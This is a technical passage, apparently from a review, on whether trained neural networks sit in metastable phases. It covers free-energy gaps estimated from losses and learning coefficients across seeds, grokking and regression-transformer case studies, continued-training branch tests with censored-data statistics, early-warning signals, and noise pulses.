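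In the linear network, whether a chain stays near the solution depends more on nβ than on whether the solution is metastable or in equilibrium. The network that ignores the weaker feature is metastable at a penalty of 0.25 and in equilibrium at 0.32, and to leave it a chain must cross a ridge of height 0.013 in the first case and 0.028 in the second. Multiplied by nβ = 30, these heights become 0.4 and 0.8, which is comparable to the ½ that a single parameter contributes through ordinary fluctuations, so neither ridge does much to hold a chain. At nβ = 5,000 they become 65 and 140, and chains would stay in both networks for longer than anyone could run them. The full network has many other directions that make escape harder than these figures suggest, which would shift the nβ at which chains begin to stay. At a high enough nβ, though, the sweep is equally stable for the metastable network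 and the one in equilibrium.

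## Comparing estimates across seeds and checkpoints

A sampling chain that starts at one trained network rarely finds solutions elsewhere in weight space. One way to look for them without much compute is to train the same architecture from many random seeds. If the networks end up in two or more phases, we can estimate from their losses and LLCs which phase has more posterior probability. Errors that would look negligible on a loss curve can reverse the result.

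### From a set of runs to a free-energy gap

The runs should differ only in their initial weights and batch order. They need the same training examples because the posterior depends on the dataset. If 5% of runs end up in a phase, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 seeds will find it, and about a 5% chance with 60 seeds.

After training, each network needs noise-free gradient descent on the full dataset, because SGD noise keeps its loss above the minimum for its phase. In the idealized noisy process at temperature T, the average excess loss is λT, where λ is the LLC. With an LLC of 100 and a temperature of 0.00001, the excess is 0.001. For a million training samples, that adds 1,000 to the free energy estimate, and this error cancels between two phases only if they have the same LLC.

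The next step is to group the networks, first by behaviour and then by loss. The LLC is a poor basis for grouping because different phases can have the same value. In the toy autoencoder, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon both have an LLC of 8.5.

Carroll and colleagues grouped transformers by behaviour without deciding in advance what to look for. They gave the same 512 sequences to up to 2,203 checkpoints from each of 24 networks, recorded each checkpoint's 8,192 predictions, and looked for the main directions in which the predictions varied. One direction separated the two strategies they were interested in. They warn that even a random walk produces smooth curves with turning points when plotted this way. They trusted the turning points in their own curves because the networks' loss on unfamiliar tasks changed direction at the same points in training.

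For two groups A and B, the free-energy gap is

F_A − F_B ≈ n(L_A − L_B) + (λ_A − λ_B) log n

and a positive value means that the posterior prefers B. L is the lowest loss in the group, expressed as a negative log probability per sample and including any penalty that plays the role of the prior. λ is the group's average LLC estimate, with the same sampler settings for both groups.

The formula does not include the number of networks in each group. That number depends on where training leads from random initial weights and on how long it lasts. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on modular addition, and 332 had not grokked by the end, so choosing the equilibrium by majority vote would have selected the networks that failed to generalize.

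Repeating the calculation along each run shows whether a change in behaviour coincides with a drop in free energy. This works only at checkpoints close to a minimum, because an estimate made on a slope does not measure the LLC. A checkpoint is close enough if noise-free gradient descent from it hardly lowers the loss and leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

### An error budget

The table shows how much small errors shift the free-energy gap. A shift of 3 units changes the posterior odds by a factor of 20.

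| Training samples | Effect of an LLC error of 1 | Effect of a loss error of 0.00001 | Loss error as costly as an LLC error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.01 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 10 | 0.000014 |
| 153,600,000 | 18.8 | 1,536 | 0.00000012 |

With a thousand samples, the LLC is the main concern. With a million, the difference between the two LLCs has to be accurate to about 0.2 to keep the error it contributes below 3 units. That is hard even for tiny models. Given the spread Chen and colleagues found between chains for the 5-gon and 6-gon, ten chains per solution leave a standard error of 0.33 in the difference, or 4.5 units at a million samples.

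The loss needs to be computed over the full training set. If the difference between two networks' losses on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.1, a random subset of 10,000 examples leaves an error of 0.001 in the average difference, which becomes 1,000 units when multiplied by a million samples. The averages also need higher precision than the usual 32-bit format, because at 153.6 million samples, rounding a loss near 1 to 32 bits can shift the gap by about 9 units.

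More seeds reduce random errors but not a bias that all the estimates share. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated LLCs for networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons. The estimates differed from theoretical values by a roughly constant factor of less than 2. Such a factor preserves the sign of an LLC difference but changes its size. In the invented example, overestimating both LLCs by 50% would raise the estimated critical sample size from 1,457 to about 2,325.

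The constant terms have no error bar because the usual procedure doesn't estimate them. They also tend to grow with the LLC difference. At ordinary bowl-shaped minima, an LLC difference of 100 means that one phase constrains 200 more parameters than the other. Each of these parameters contributes −½ log 2π to the constant, about −184 in total, along with terms for curvature and the prior. For comparison, the complexity term for the same difference is 1,382 at a million samples. Leaving out the constants therefore makes the sign of a gap of a few dozen units unreliable.

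### Transformers that stay at ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to solve small regression problems from examples. Each training sequence contains 16 input-label pairs. The input is a list of eight random numbers, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights are called the task. The network predicts each label from the pairs before it. For each network, they drew the tasks from a fixed list of M tasks, with M between 1 and 32,768. One additional network got a new task for every sequence.

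A network can solve this problem with ridge regression, which estimates the task from the examples and works for any task. It can also memorize the list of M tasks and weight each one by how well it fits the examples so far. This specialized method has lower expected loss on the training distribution for every finite M, but it does badly on new tasks.

| Number of tasks M | Course of training |
|---|---|
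| 8 or fewer | Goes almost directly to the specialized solution |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then specializes |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two, with the loss still falling slowly |
| 362 or more | Reaches ridge regression and stays |

Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern with the free-energy formula. They expect a longer list to shrink the specialized solution's loss advantage and raise its LLC. For small M, the specialized solution has both lower loss and lower LLC, so the formula never favours ridge regression. For intermediate M, ridge regression has lower LLC but higher loss, so the formula favours it early in training and the specialized solution later.

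Their estimates partly confirm this. The LLC of the specialized networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the detours began. It unexpectedly levelled off above M = 32, and they suspect that these networks only approximate the specialized solution. Above the threshold there is no specialized network to measure, so the free-energy gap is unknown in the range where metastability is in question.

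The theory predicts that the specialized solution should eventually win for every M, provided that the network can represent it. Carroll and colleagues discuss four possible reasons why networks with 362 or more tasks never left ridge regression:

- The network may lack the capacity to represent a good specialized solution. Smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds, which fits this explanation.
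- Training may have been too short. The turn away from ridge regression came later as M grew, but near the threshold it came around step 29,000 of 150,000, so the end of training does not obviously cut it off.
- The network may lose its ability to change. The estimated LLC of all the networks fell at a late stage, and in earlier work on similar transformers many weights collapsed to zero during such a fall.
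- Training may simply not follow the posterior.

The LLC cannot exceed half the number of parameters, which is 1.325 million for these networks. At the 153.6 million sequences used in training, the complexity term is therefore at most 25 million units, whichever solution is simpler.

We can compare this with the loss advantage of the specialized solution at M = 362. Five examples leave three of the task's eight dimensions undetermined, which adds at least 3 to ridge regression's expected squared error. The specialized solution only has to choose among 362 candidate tasks, and five examples are usually enough to identify the right one. A bound on the probability of choosing the wrong task shows that its added error is below 0.9. Together with similar bounds after six and seven examples, this gives the specialized solution an advantage of at least 0.3, averaged over the 16 predictions.

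The labels have a noise variance of 0.125, so an advantage of 0.3 in squared error corresponds to 0.3 × 16/(2 × 0.125), or about 19 units of negative log probability per sequence. Over all the sequences, the advantage totals 2.9 billion units, more than a hundred times the largest possible complexity term. A network with only 1% of this advantage would still have the lower free energy, unless the unknown constants were enormous.

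So a shortage of data, in the Bayesian sense, can't explain why these networks stayed at ridge regression. A decaying learning rate can't explain it either, since the rate rose for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed at its maximum. Either the architecture can't represent even a crude version of the specialized solution for 362 tasks, or ridge regression is metastable under the posterior. Metastability seems more likely, because networks of the same size specialized to 128 tasks and partly specialized to 256. The networks might still have left ridge regression with longer training.

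However, all 24 networks started from the same initial weights and used a single seed. The nine finite values of M at or above 362 are therefore not independent trials, and another initialization might have a different threshold.

In a related task, a limit on capacity seems to be the better explanation. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. For intermediate K, the networks first learned to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, and later switched to recognizing which of the K chains had produced it.

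The time between these two changes grew in proportion to (K₂ − K)^(−2), where K₂ is a threshold, so halving the distance to the threshold made the general solution last four times as long. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above K₂ the network keeps the general solution indefinitely. Their analysis suggests that a network above K₂ cannot reliably store and retrieve any of the chains. If they are right, the general solution is the best one the architecture allows above K₂, so a network that keeps it is not trapped.

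*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers another explanation, in which the threshold only appears to exist. In its model, evidence for memorization grows more slowly than the number of training samples N, as N^(1−α). The network switches to memorization when this evidence outweighs the complexity penalty, so the waiting time grows as the penalty to the power 1/(1−α). If α is 0.5, doubling the penalty quadruples the wait. At high task diversity, the switch comes after any practical training run has ended.

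Departure times below the threshold could distinguish these accounts. If the wait diverges at 400 tasks with an exponent of 2, it is 4 times as long at 300 tasks as at 200, and 16 times as long at 350. If it instead grows as the square of the number of tasks, the factors are about 2.3 and 3.1. Final checkpoints from one training length aren't enough to distinguish the two.

### Learning coefficients through grokking

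In the regression transformers, the later solution generally had the higher LLC. In grokking, the later solution seems to have the lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of networks that learn addition modulo a prime p using K hidden neurons that square their input.

Each neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing weights. Doubling all the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves its output unchanged, so each neuron has 3p − 1 directions that matter. If no other degeneracy exists, the LLC of the trained network is half the total:

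λ = K(3p − 1)/2

If the memorizing solution's hidden weights have barely moved from their random starting values and only the output layer has fitted the data, the LLC is at most pK/2, because the output layer has pK weights.

In the main experiment, where p was 53 and K was 1,024, these formulas give an LLC of at most 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for generalizing, but the account of grokking requires generalizing to have the lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues point out that a trained network may effectively use fewer than K distinct neurons, which would lower its LLC. A generalizing network would have to use fewer than about 344 to fall below the memorizing bound.

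The generalizing formula also can't be right at these settings. There are only 53² = 2,809 possible inputs, each with 53 outputs, so the loss depends on the weights through at most 148,877 numbers. At an ordinary solution, the LLC is half the number of directions that change those outputs, so it can't exceed about 74,400. The formula assumes that the inputs vary enough to distinguish all the quadratic functions the network can compute, but pairs of whole numbers in this encoding don't.

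The case for a move to lower LLC therefore rests on the measured rise and fall of the LLC during training. The sum of the loss's curvatures, a more familiar measure of sharpness, followed a similar path until the end of grokking. After that, the curvature sum rose again, while the LLC estimate kept falling until it levelled off. This is evidence that the estimate measures something other than total sharpness.

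The absolute size of an estimate means little. When Cullen and colleagues varied the sampler's localization strength and step size, the estimates for one trained network changed by orders of magnitude. They recommend keeping the sampler settings fixed and comparing estimates from the same estimator. Fixed settings can still distort a comparison, because two solutions may have different numbers of directions that are too flat for the sampler to detect. Repeating the comparison at several localization strengths would show whether the ordering stays the same.

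Equal training losses don't quite guarantee that the generalizing solution has the lower free energy, either. Carroll and colleagues note that the lower-order terms could produce a switch from a complex solution to a simple one. If the losses are equal, the two phases have equal free energy at

n = exp(difference in constants / difference in LLCs)

If the LLCs differ by 10 and the constant term favours memorization by 60 units, the posterior prefers the memorizing solution, despite its higher LLC, until the sample size reaches n ≈ 403. The switch at that point would also provide the Bayesian antecedent that grokking otherwise seems to lack.

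Cullen and colleagues also measured how severe grokking was at different learning rates. They averaged the gap between training and validation accuracy over each run, but set the score to zero if validation accuracy ended below 95%. A network that never generalizes therefore gets the same score as one that generalizes immediately. Higher learning rates gave lower scores and lower LLC peaks. A metastability test needs to count the runs that never generalized separately, since those networks may be the trapped ones.

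### Free energy and waiting times in 500 runs

If the free-energy gap predicted how long a network takes to leave a phase, comparing seeds would answer a second question as well. Lakkapragada tested this on addition modulo 53, with 40% of all possible sums as training data. For the 168 networks that grokked, he compared the change in free energy with the time between memorizing and generalizing. His hypothesis was

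r ∝ exp(β ΔF)

The sign convention is inconsistent. The formula borrows from the theory of reaction rates, but r is a waiting time, measured in training steps, rather than a rate. The paper defines ΔF as the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it, so ΔF is positive when the free energy falls, but the paper also requires it to be negative.

With either sign, the formula predicts that the logarithm of r rises with ΔF. The fitted line slopes downwards, but the paper counts this as agreement. Networks with a larger drop in free energy grokked sooner if the plotted values are before minus after, and later if they are after minus before. The line can't support a physical conclusion until we know which difference was plotted.

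The repeat on 60 toy autoencoders has the same problem. Lakkapragada judged it inconclusive, partly because the line sloped upwards, which the printed formula predicts. The waiting times also fell into three clusters. He detected transitions by looking for large drops in a smoothed loss curve, and he suspects that this method helped create the clusters.

The weak fit on modular addition is less informative than it looks, because even a correct law would fit single runs badly unless the barriers differed a lot. In simple escape over a barrier, waiting times for identical networks vary at random, following an exponential distribution. The logarithm of the waiting time has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which corresponds to a factor of 3.6 in the time itself. Errors in the LLC also flatten the fitted line by adding noise to the horizontal axis. With about 1,120 training examples, an LLC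 error of 10 shifts the free energy by 70 units.

Leaving out the 332 networks that didn't grok also introduces bias by removing the longest waits. A better design would change one setting at a time, train dozens of seeds at each value, and use a method that accounts for runs that had not changed when training stopped. The random error in the average logarithm of the waiting time falls from 1.28 with one seed to about 0.18 with 50 seeds per setting.

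Even a perfect measurement of both endpoints would leave out the barrier. *How to explain grokking* uses Eyring's formula from chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction is proportional to

exp(−(F₁ − F₀)/T)

Here F₀ is the free energy of the starting state and F₁ is the free energy of the transition state, the highest point the system has to pass. The wait doesn't depend on the free energy of the final state, so lowering that from 5 units below F₀ to 50 units below leaves the wait unchanged if F₁ stays the same.

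The two quantities can still be correlated. In the linear network with weight decay, reducing the penalty from 0.25 to 0.03 increases the drop in loss from 0.039 to about 0.28 and lowers the barrier from 0.013 to about 0.00002. A plot of waiting time against the drop would show a strong relationship, because the penalty controls both. Chemists find similar regularities within families of closely related reactions. There is no reason to expect the same relationship between unrelated phases. In one counterexample, no SGD run left the 5-gon for the 6-gon.

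Changing the amount of data can also produce a correlation between the wait and the drop in free energy. *Generalization in Learning* (2026) applies Eyring's formula to the original grokking experiments, in which the time to reach 99% held-out accuracy fell exponentially as the training fraction rose. If more data leaves fewer ways to memorize, as *How to explain grokking* argues, the starting state's free energy F₀ rises closer to the top of the barrier. If the generalizing solution's free energy stays the same, the drop to it also grows. Larger drops would then accompany shorter waits, even though only the change in the barrier affected the wait.

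### Comparisons that remain informative

Agreement between seeds is weak evidence of equilibrium, because the same initialization scheme and optimizer can lead every run into the same metastable state. If 20 out of 20 networks behave alike, up to about 14% of runs could still end in another phase, at 95% confidence. There may also be a phase that training never reaches from random weights. More varied starting points, such as different initial weight sizes, widen the search for other phases.

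Disagreement is worth more. If a few seeds reach a lower loss with different behaviour, the architecture can represent a better solution and ordinary training can find it. Whether the posterior prefers that solution depends on the free-energy gap. The sign is safest when the loss term exceeds the largest possible complexity term, as it probably does for the regression transformers. With d parameters, this requires

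n × (loss difference) > (d/2) log n

by a margin wide enough to cover the constants. No LLC estimate is needed. For a network with a million parameters and ten million training samples, the loss difference has to be well above 0.8, so the test will often be inconclusive for large networks.

When the losses are practically equal, the sign of the LLC difference is the most useful quantity. A single pair of networks is not enough to establish it, but it deserves some trust if the estimates from the two groups of seeds hardly overlap, the ordering holds at several localization strengths and sample sizes nβ, and the difference is large compared with plausible constants.

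A change in the LLC during training is informative only relative to a suitable baseline. The estimate can rise when a transformer leaves ridge regression and fall when a network groks, so the direction of the change is not enough. Earlier work on the regression transformers found that the LLC can also fall while a network's predictions on its training distribution stay roughly the same. Carroll and colleagues used the network trained on unlimited tasks as their baseline, because it has no memorized solution to move to. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC rose above that baseline at about the step where the network began to specialize. For larger intermediate values, the rise was weak or absent, possibly because it was hidden by the late fall in the LLC that all the networks shared.

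## Continuing the training unchanged

Continuing training with every setting unchanged directly tests whether a network will eventually leave its present phase, while LLC estimates and comparisons between seeds give only indirect evidence. If the network leaves, that settles the question. If it stays, the result limits how soon it is likely to leave. Neither outcome shows which phase has the higher posterior probability.

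### Branching from one checkpoint

The test needs a checkpoint that holds the full state of training, including the optimizer's running averages and the step counter that drives the learning-rate schedule.

It is easy to forget to restore the optimizer's running averages. Adam and similar optimizers divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. When the gradients are mostly noise, successive ones partly cancel, and with the usual settings a typical update is about 0.23 times the learning rate. Right after a reset, the averages contain only one gradient, so the first update to every parameter equals the full learning rate. Restarting with a fresh optimizer therefore makes the first step more than four times its usual size.

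On one account of grokking, the optimizer's running averages determine the length of the delay. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* reports that for addition modulo 41, the generalizing solution was at first 721 times too sharp for the optimizer to settle in, and that the averages took about 200,000 steps to grow large enough. But gradients older than a few thousand steps have little effect on averages with these settings. The growth must therefore come from the gradients themselves, so resetting the averages would probably affect the delay only briefly.

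This test continues training from the checkpoint in several copies, or branches, which use the same training data and the same rule for drawing batches but different random seeds for the batch order. If training uses the full dataset at every step and no dropout, as in the ordinary runs of Chan and colleagues, the branches will be identical apart from rounding errors. One branch is then enough, and the statistics below don't apply.

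The criterion for leaving should be an absolute threshold that the network must meet at several evaluations in a row. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) first used half of each run's own maximum, until a late outlier in one run made that rule fail. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) required 98% accuracy at three consecutive evaluations, because accuracy at high learning rates could cross the threshold repeatedly without settling.

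Choosing how long to continue training is harder, because the speed of earlier learning is a poor guide. In Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment, the network trapped with one feature took about 550 times as long to learn both features as the network that started from random weights. A third network, which started with neither feature, took more than 56,000 steps to learn its first, so a test of 50,000 steps would have missed the change. It then got stuck again.

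*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can train a network forever to prove that it never groks. The paper fits a curve for the time to generalize at each training-set size, and assumes that a run will never generalize if it has not done so 1,000 steps after the fitted time. Such a curve can use only runs that did generalize, so it tends to underestimate the time needed. If a network leaves a metastable state at random, at a constant rate, there is a 37% chance that it will still be in that state after the average time to leave.

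### After the learning rate has decayed

Many final checkpoints come from the end of a learning-rate decay, when the network is nearly frozen.

Learning rate decay removes most of the chance to escape. Suppose a barrier is 8 times the temperature at the initial learning rate, and the learning rate then falls linearly to zero over 100,000 steps. The total chance of escape during the decay is only about the same as in 10,000 steps at the initial learning rate, and about 96% of it falls in the first quarter of the decay.

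A lower learning rate also slows drift. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With a rate of 0.001 and a strength of 1, common values in grokking experiments, the weights shrink on a timescale of 1,000 steps. At a hundredth of that rate, the timescale is 100,000 steps.

To find out whether a network would have left its current state at its working learning rate, we should continue training from the last checkpoint before the rate began to decay. If no such checkpoint exists, raising the rate again is an intervention, so if the network then leaves, this doesn't show that it would have left under the original training process.

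### When no branch leaves

Suppose every branch has the same small chance r of leaving at each step. The chance that K branches all stay for T steps is about exp(−rKT). A null result rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would make it less than 5% likely. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this gives

r < 3/(KT)

Twenty branches of 50,000 steps add up to a million steps, so the rate r is below 3 in a million per step. The median wait, (ln 2)/r, is therefore more than about 231,000 steps.

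This bound extends far beyond the 50,000 steps tested only because it assumes a constant rate. Without that assumption, the result shows only that fewer than about 14% of such branches would leave within 50,000 steps. That may be enough to reject a claim with a short horizon. If half of all branches left within 50,000 steps, the chance that all 20 would stay is about one in a million.

The formula gives the same bound for 1,000 branches of 1,000 steps, but a change that needs 5,000 steps to build up can't appear in any of them, because they all start from the same weights. It is better to make each branch as long as the claim requires and use the remaining compute for more branches. Ruling out a median wait of 500,000 steps takes about 2.2 million steps in total.

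A network in equilibrium would also produce a null result, so this test can't distinguish it from a trapped one like the 5-gon in the toy autoencoder.

### Censored runs and changing rates

Often only some branches leave. For the rest, we know only that the wait is longer than the horizon. Statisticians call such data right-censored. According to *DeepSurv*, a paper on predicting how long patients survive, discarding them can bias a model.

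If branches leave at a constant rate, the estimate of that rate is the number of departures divided by the total number of steps all branches spent waiting. Suppose 6 of 20 branches leave, after 25,000 steps on average, and the other 14 stay for the full 50,000. The total is 850,000 steps, so the estimated rate is about 7 departures per million steps and the average wait is about 142,000 steps. Averaging only the six branches that left would give 25,000 steps.

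Published averages can have this bias. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks with a disturbance that delayed grokking. Two had not grokked when training stopped at 50,000 steps. The reported average of 22,664 steps seems to cover only the other 28. If so, the average for all 30 is at least 24,486 steps, because the remaining two would each need at least 50,000, and the estimated delay rises from 8,304 steps to at least 10,126.

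These methods also assume independent censoring, as *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains. Stopping a branch because it looks hopeless would violate this assumption, since the remaining branches would be an unrepresentative sample.

A changing rate is a more serious problem. Suppose a network drifts slowly towards a better phase and every branch arrives after about 60,000 steps. Twenty branches of 50,000 steps would show no departures, and the formula would put the median wait above 231,000. The Weibull model, a standard tool for survival data, shows how much the assumption matters. In this model the rate is proportional to t^(ρ−1), where t is the time since branching, and a rate that grows with time has ρ above 1. The same null result then gives these bounds:

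| ρ | Rate of leaving | Median wait is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls with time | 1,070,000 steps |
| 1 | Constant | 231,000 steps |
| 2 | Grows in proportion to time | 107,000 steps |
| 4 | Grows as the cube of time | 73,000 steps |

We can tell which row applies from departures, but not from a null result. If the rate of departure is constant, waiting times vary widely. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, and all of them acquired the ability under study between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. If the rate had been constant from the start of training, that ratio would typically exceed 100, so a rare random event didn't determine when these networks acquired the ability.

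Grokking times are less uniform. In five runs by Truong and colleagues, networks learned addition modulo 97 after 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500 steps. If the chance of grokking were the same at every step, with the same average time, there would be only about a 4% chance that all five runs took at least 9,200 steps. This is modest evidence that something builds up during the delay. But the runs had different initial weights, so branches from a single checkpoint would be a cleaner test.

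### Signs that a change is under way

If something builds up during the wait, measuring it may make it possible to stop waiting sooner. The first attempts used the loss curve. Notsawo and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps. Across settings, the strength of the oscillations showed a pattern similar to that of validation accuracy at step 10,000. This helps choose settings likely to produce grokking, but it doesn't predict when a particular run will grok. High learning rates also strengthened the oscillations without necessarily leading to grokking, and the researchers reported no false-alarm rate.

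Truong and colleagues looked inside the network instead. They recorded the activations of the last hidden layer on 512 training examples and calculated the share p_k of their variance along each of d principal directions. The normalized spectral entropy is

H = −(sum of p_k log p_k) / log d

H is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies along a single one. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 by the time the networks grokked, which happened at step 14,360 on average. A rapid fall in H preceded grokking in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps.

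The paper also presents 0.609 as a threshold that every network crosses before it groks. That can't be right if H falls steadily, as the paper describes, because 0.609 is the average value at grokking. In the five replication runs listed above, three networks still had entropy above 0.609 when they grokked. The forecasts of the grokking time are also less precise than the headline error of 4.1%, which applies one step before grokking. For a single run, the 95% interval is about ±6,000 steps.

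Entropy can fall without generalization following. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention, on addition modulo 41. Its entropy dropped to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They treat this as a network that doesn't grok. However, the perceptron in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* did generalize on the same modulus, after a delay of about 200,000 steps with different settings. The entropy drop may therefore look like a false alarm only because Truong and colleagues' run ended before the network could generalize.

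Xu's signal is the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Two runs start from the same weights. One takes a step on batch A and then a step on batch B, and the other uses the batches in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between their final weights, divided by the product of the two step lengths. It is zero on a loss surface without curvature.

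Xu tested it on two tasks other than modular arithmetic: translating simple commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking the depth of nested parentheses. The defect rose before generalization in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked and in all 15 parenthesis runs that did. For the commands, a fitted power law relates the lead to the grokking time t:

lead ≈ 0.149 t^1.18

This law can't hold for slow runs, because for runs longer than about 39,000 steps it predicts a lead longer than the entire run. The slowest run took 115,000 steps. A very long lead is also less useful than it sounds, because an alarm in the first few percent of training may only mark an early stage that every network goes through. Only one run on each task failed to grok, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

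Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) measured false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the log-probabilities that a transformer gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples and fitted a linear model to how these changed over short windows. The alarm went off when the linear model's error exceeded ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows.

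On new seeds, the alarm detected 4 of 5 grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps and a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426. It also went off in 6 of the 12 runs that didn't grok, so 4 of its 10 alarms were correct. On another set of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms and detected nothing. Training lasted at most 6,000 steps, so some of the false alarms might have come from networks that would have grokked later.

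### An exception in language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small algorithmic tasks. Howe's study is the main exception, although its most careful tests used two-layer transformers and artificial languages. It is about induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Induction heads rely on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which attends to the word just before the current one.

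In the 30 transformers, the previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the network could copy repeated text. Networks that crossed it earlier tended to learn to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The best threshold on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe also built networks that could not acquire the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of these 15 networks triggered an alarm. In a second kind of language, where attending to the previous word was useful in itself, the same rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not acquire the ability. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying, but zero false alarms in ten networks is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to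 26%.

The first version of the forecast added a fixed number of steps to the time of the alarm. It worked on two new configurations, but halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the emergence of copying 2.27 times as long. A ratio worked better across 80 runs, in which copying emerged at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe fixed a range around this ratio in advance and tested it at a new learning rate, where it contained all five outcomes. Calibrating such a forecast therefore requires earlier runs, and developers of very large models may have only one.

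Public checkpoints of larger language models show the same order of events. After a billion training tokens, OLMo-2 had the previous-token head but could not copy. The next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens, could copy. In Pythia-70m, a small model, the induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36. A network may not stay in its new phase, so a continued-training test should keep running after the first departure.

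### Random crossings may give no warning

These signals work because part of the new solution forms before the behaviour changes. If a network instead stays behind a barrier until noise carries it over, there may be no such early change to measure.

Many of the warning signals used to study ecosystems and the climate rely on critical slowing down. When a state is about to lose its stability, the valley around it flattens, so the system recovers more slowly from disturbances and fluctuates more. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this method, including that the state ends because it loses stability, rather than because noise pushes it over a barrier that still exists. In a continued-training test, the settings and the loss surface stay the same, so the valley around a trapped network should not flatten unless the network drifts along it.

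Simulations support this concern. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, constant strong noise made a system switch states without consistent warning signals. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cites Drake's contrary view that such switches can be anticipated, but only by weighing the evidence against the consequences of false alarms. Even when a system does lose stability, the usual indicators sometimes appear only very close to the transition, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

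In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings showed that testing a signal only on historical cases that ended in a transition can make it look as if a chance transition came with a warning. A system that crosses a barrier by chance must first move up it, so its record shows a trend just before the crossing. Their later paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any large random excursion can show the same trend, even if the system then falls back.

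If a measurement rises before some branches leave, we can check how often it rises by the same amount in branches that stay, a comparison that historical records don't allow. Even a real signal would be brief. With uniform noise, the final climb takes about as long as sliding back down, perhaps a few thousand steps, even if the wait before it lasted millions. Until the climb begins, we can forecast at most the rate of leaving.

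### Whether grokking is a transition at all

Two phases with a barrier between them are typical of a first-order transition, so it matters whether grokking is one. Physicists test for a transition by increasing the system size and checking whether the change keeps getting sharper. A steep accuracy curve at one size isn't enough evidence, because a gradual change can also look steep.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this test to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), using the prime modulus as the size. They trained the same transformer on 13 primes with 10 training fractions and 50 seeds for each combination, then on six primes up to 397 with more closely spaced fractions. For each network, they compared the variance of its activations along the five leading directions with that along all the others.

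The change became sharper for larger primes. Curves of the Binder cumulant, a statistic based on the spread between seeds, crossed near a common training fraction, about 0.39 in the first set of runs and 0.42 in the second. The largest variance between seeds also kept growing with the prime. A model with unlimited growth fitted better than one that levels off, by 11.4 points on the Akaike information criterion in the first set and 16.8 in the second. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence. But Bi and colleagues tested only one formula for levelling off, and the second comparison used only six primes.

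The type of transition remains unresolved. At the two largest primes, the Binder cumulant became negative, which suggests a first-order transition. However, a first-order transition should also split the seeds into two groups, one for each coexisting phase, and the measured distributions had only one peak.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) varied network size instead and found that the scaling of gradient cascades changed when learning occurred. Its main task had only four examples, used for both training and evaluation, so it did not test delayed generalization.

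Bi and colleagues measured their networks near the end of training, which lasted at most 40,000 steps. Grokking tends to be slow close to the boundary, so some networks there may not have finished. Continuing a sample of those runs to 80,000 steps would show whether the boundary moves to smaller training fractions. If it does, the boundary's measured position partly reflects the length of training rather than a limit on what the networks eventually learn.

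## Raising the noise or changing the regularization

If no branch leaves within the number of steps we can run, we can try to make leaving easier. A network that needs noise to cross a barrier should leave sooner when the noise is stronger. With a barrier of 12 times the temperature, doubling the learning rate shortens the expected wait by a factor of about 400, and by another factor of 2 because each step is longer. We could then measure the wait at several higher noise levels and extrapolate back to the original level.

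This saves a lot of computation, but it changes the process we want to study. At twice the learning rate, training may favour a different phase, or the larger steps may push the network out of a phase it would otherwise never have left.

### A pulse of noise

The basic test is a temporary rise in noise, or pulse:

1. Branch the checkpoint into 20 or more copies with different random seeds, and continue some of them unchanged as a baseline.
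2. In the other copies, double the learning rate or halve the batch size.
3. At several points during the pulse, save each copy, return the saved version to the original settings, and train it until its loss levels off.
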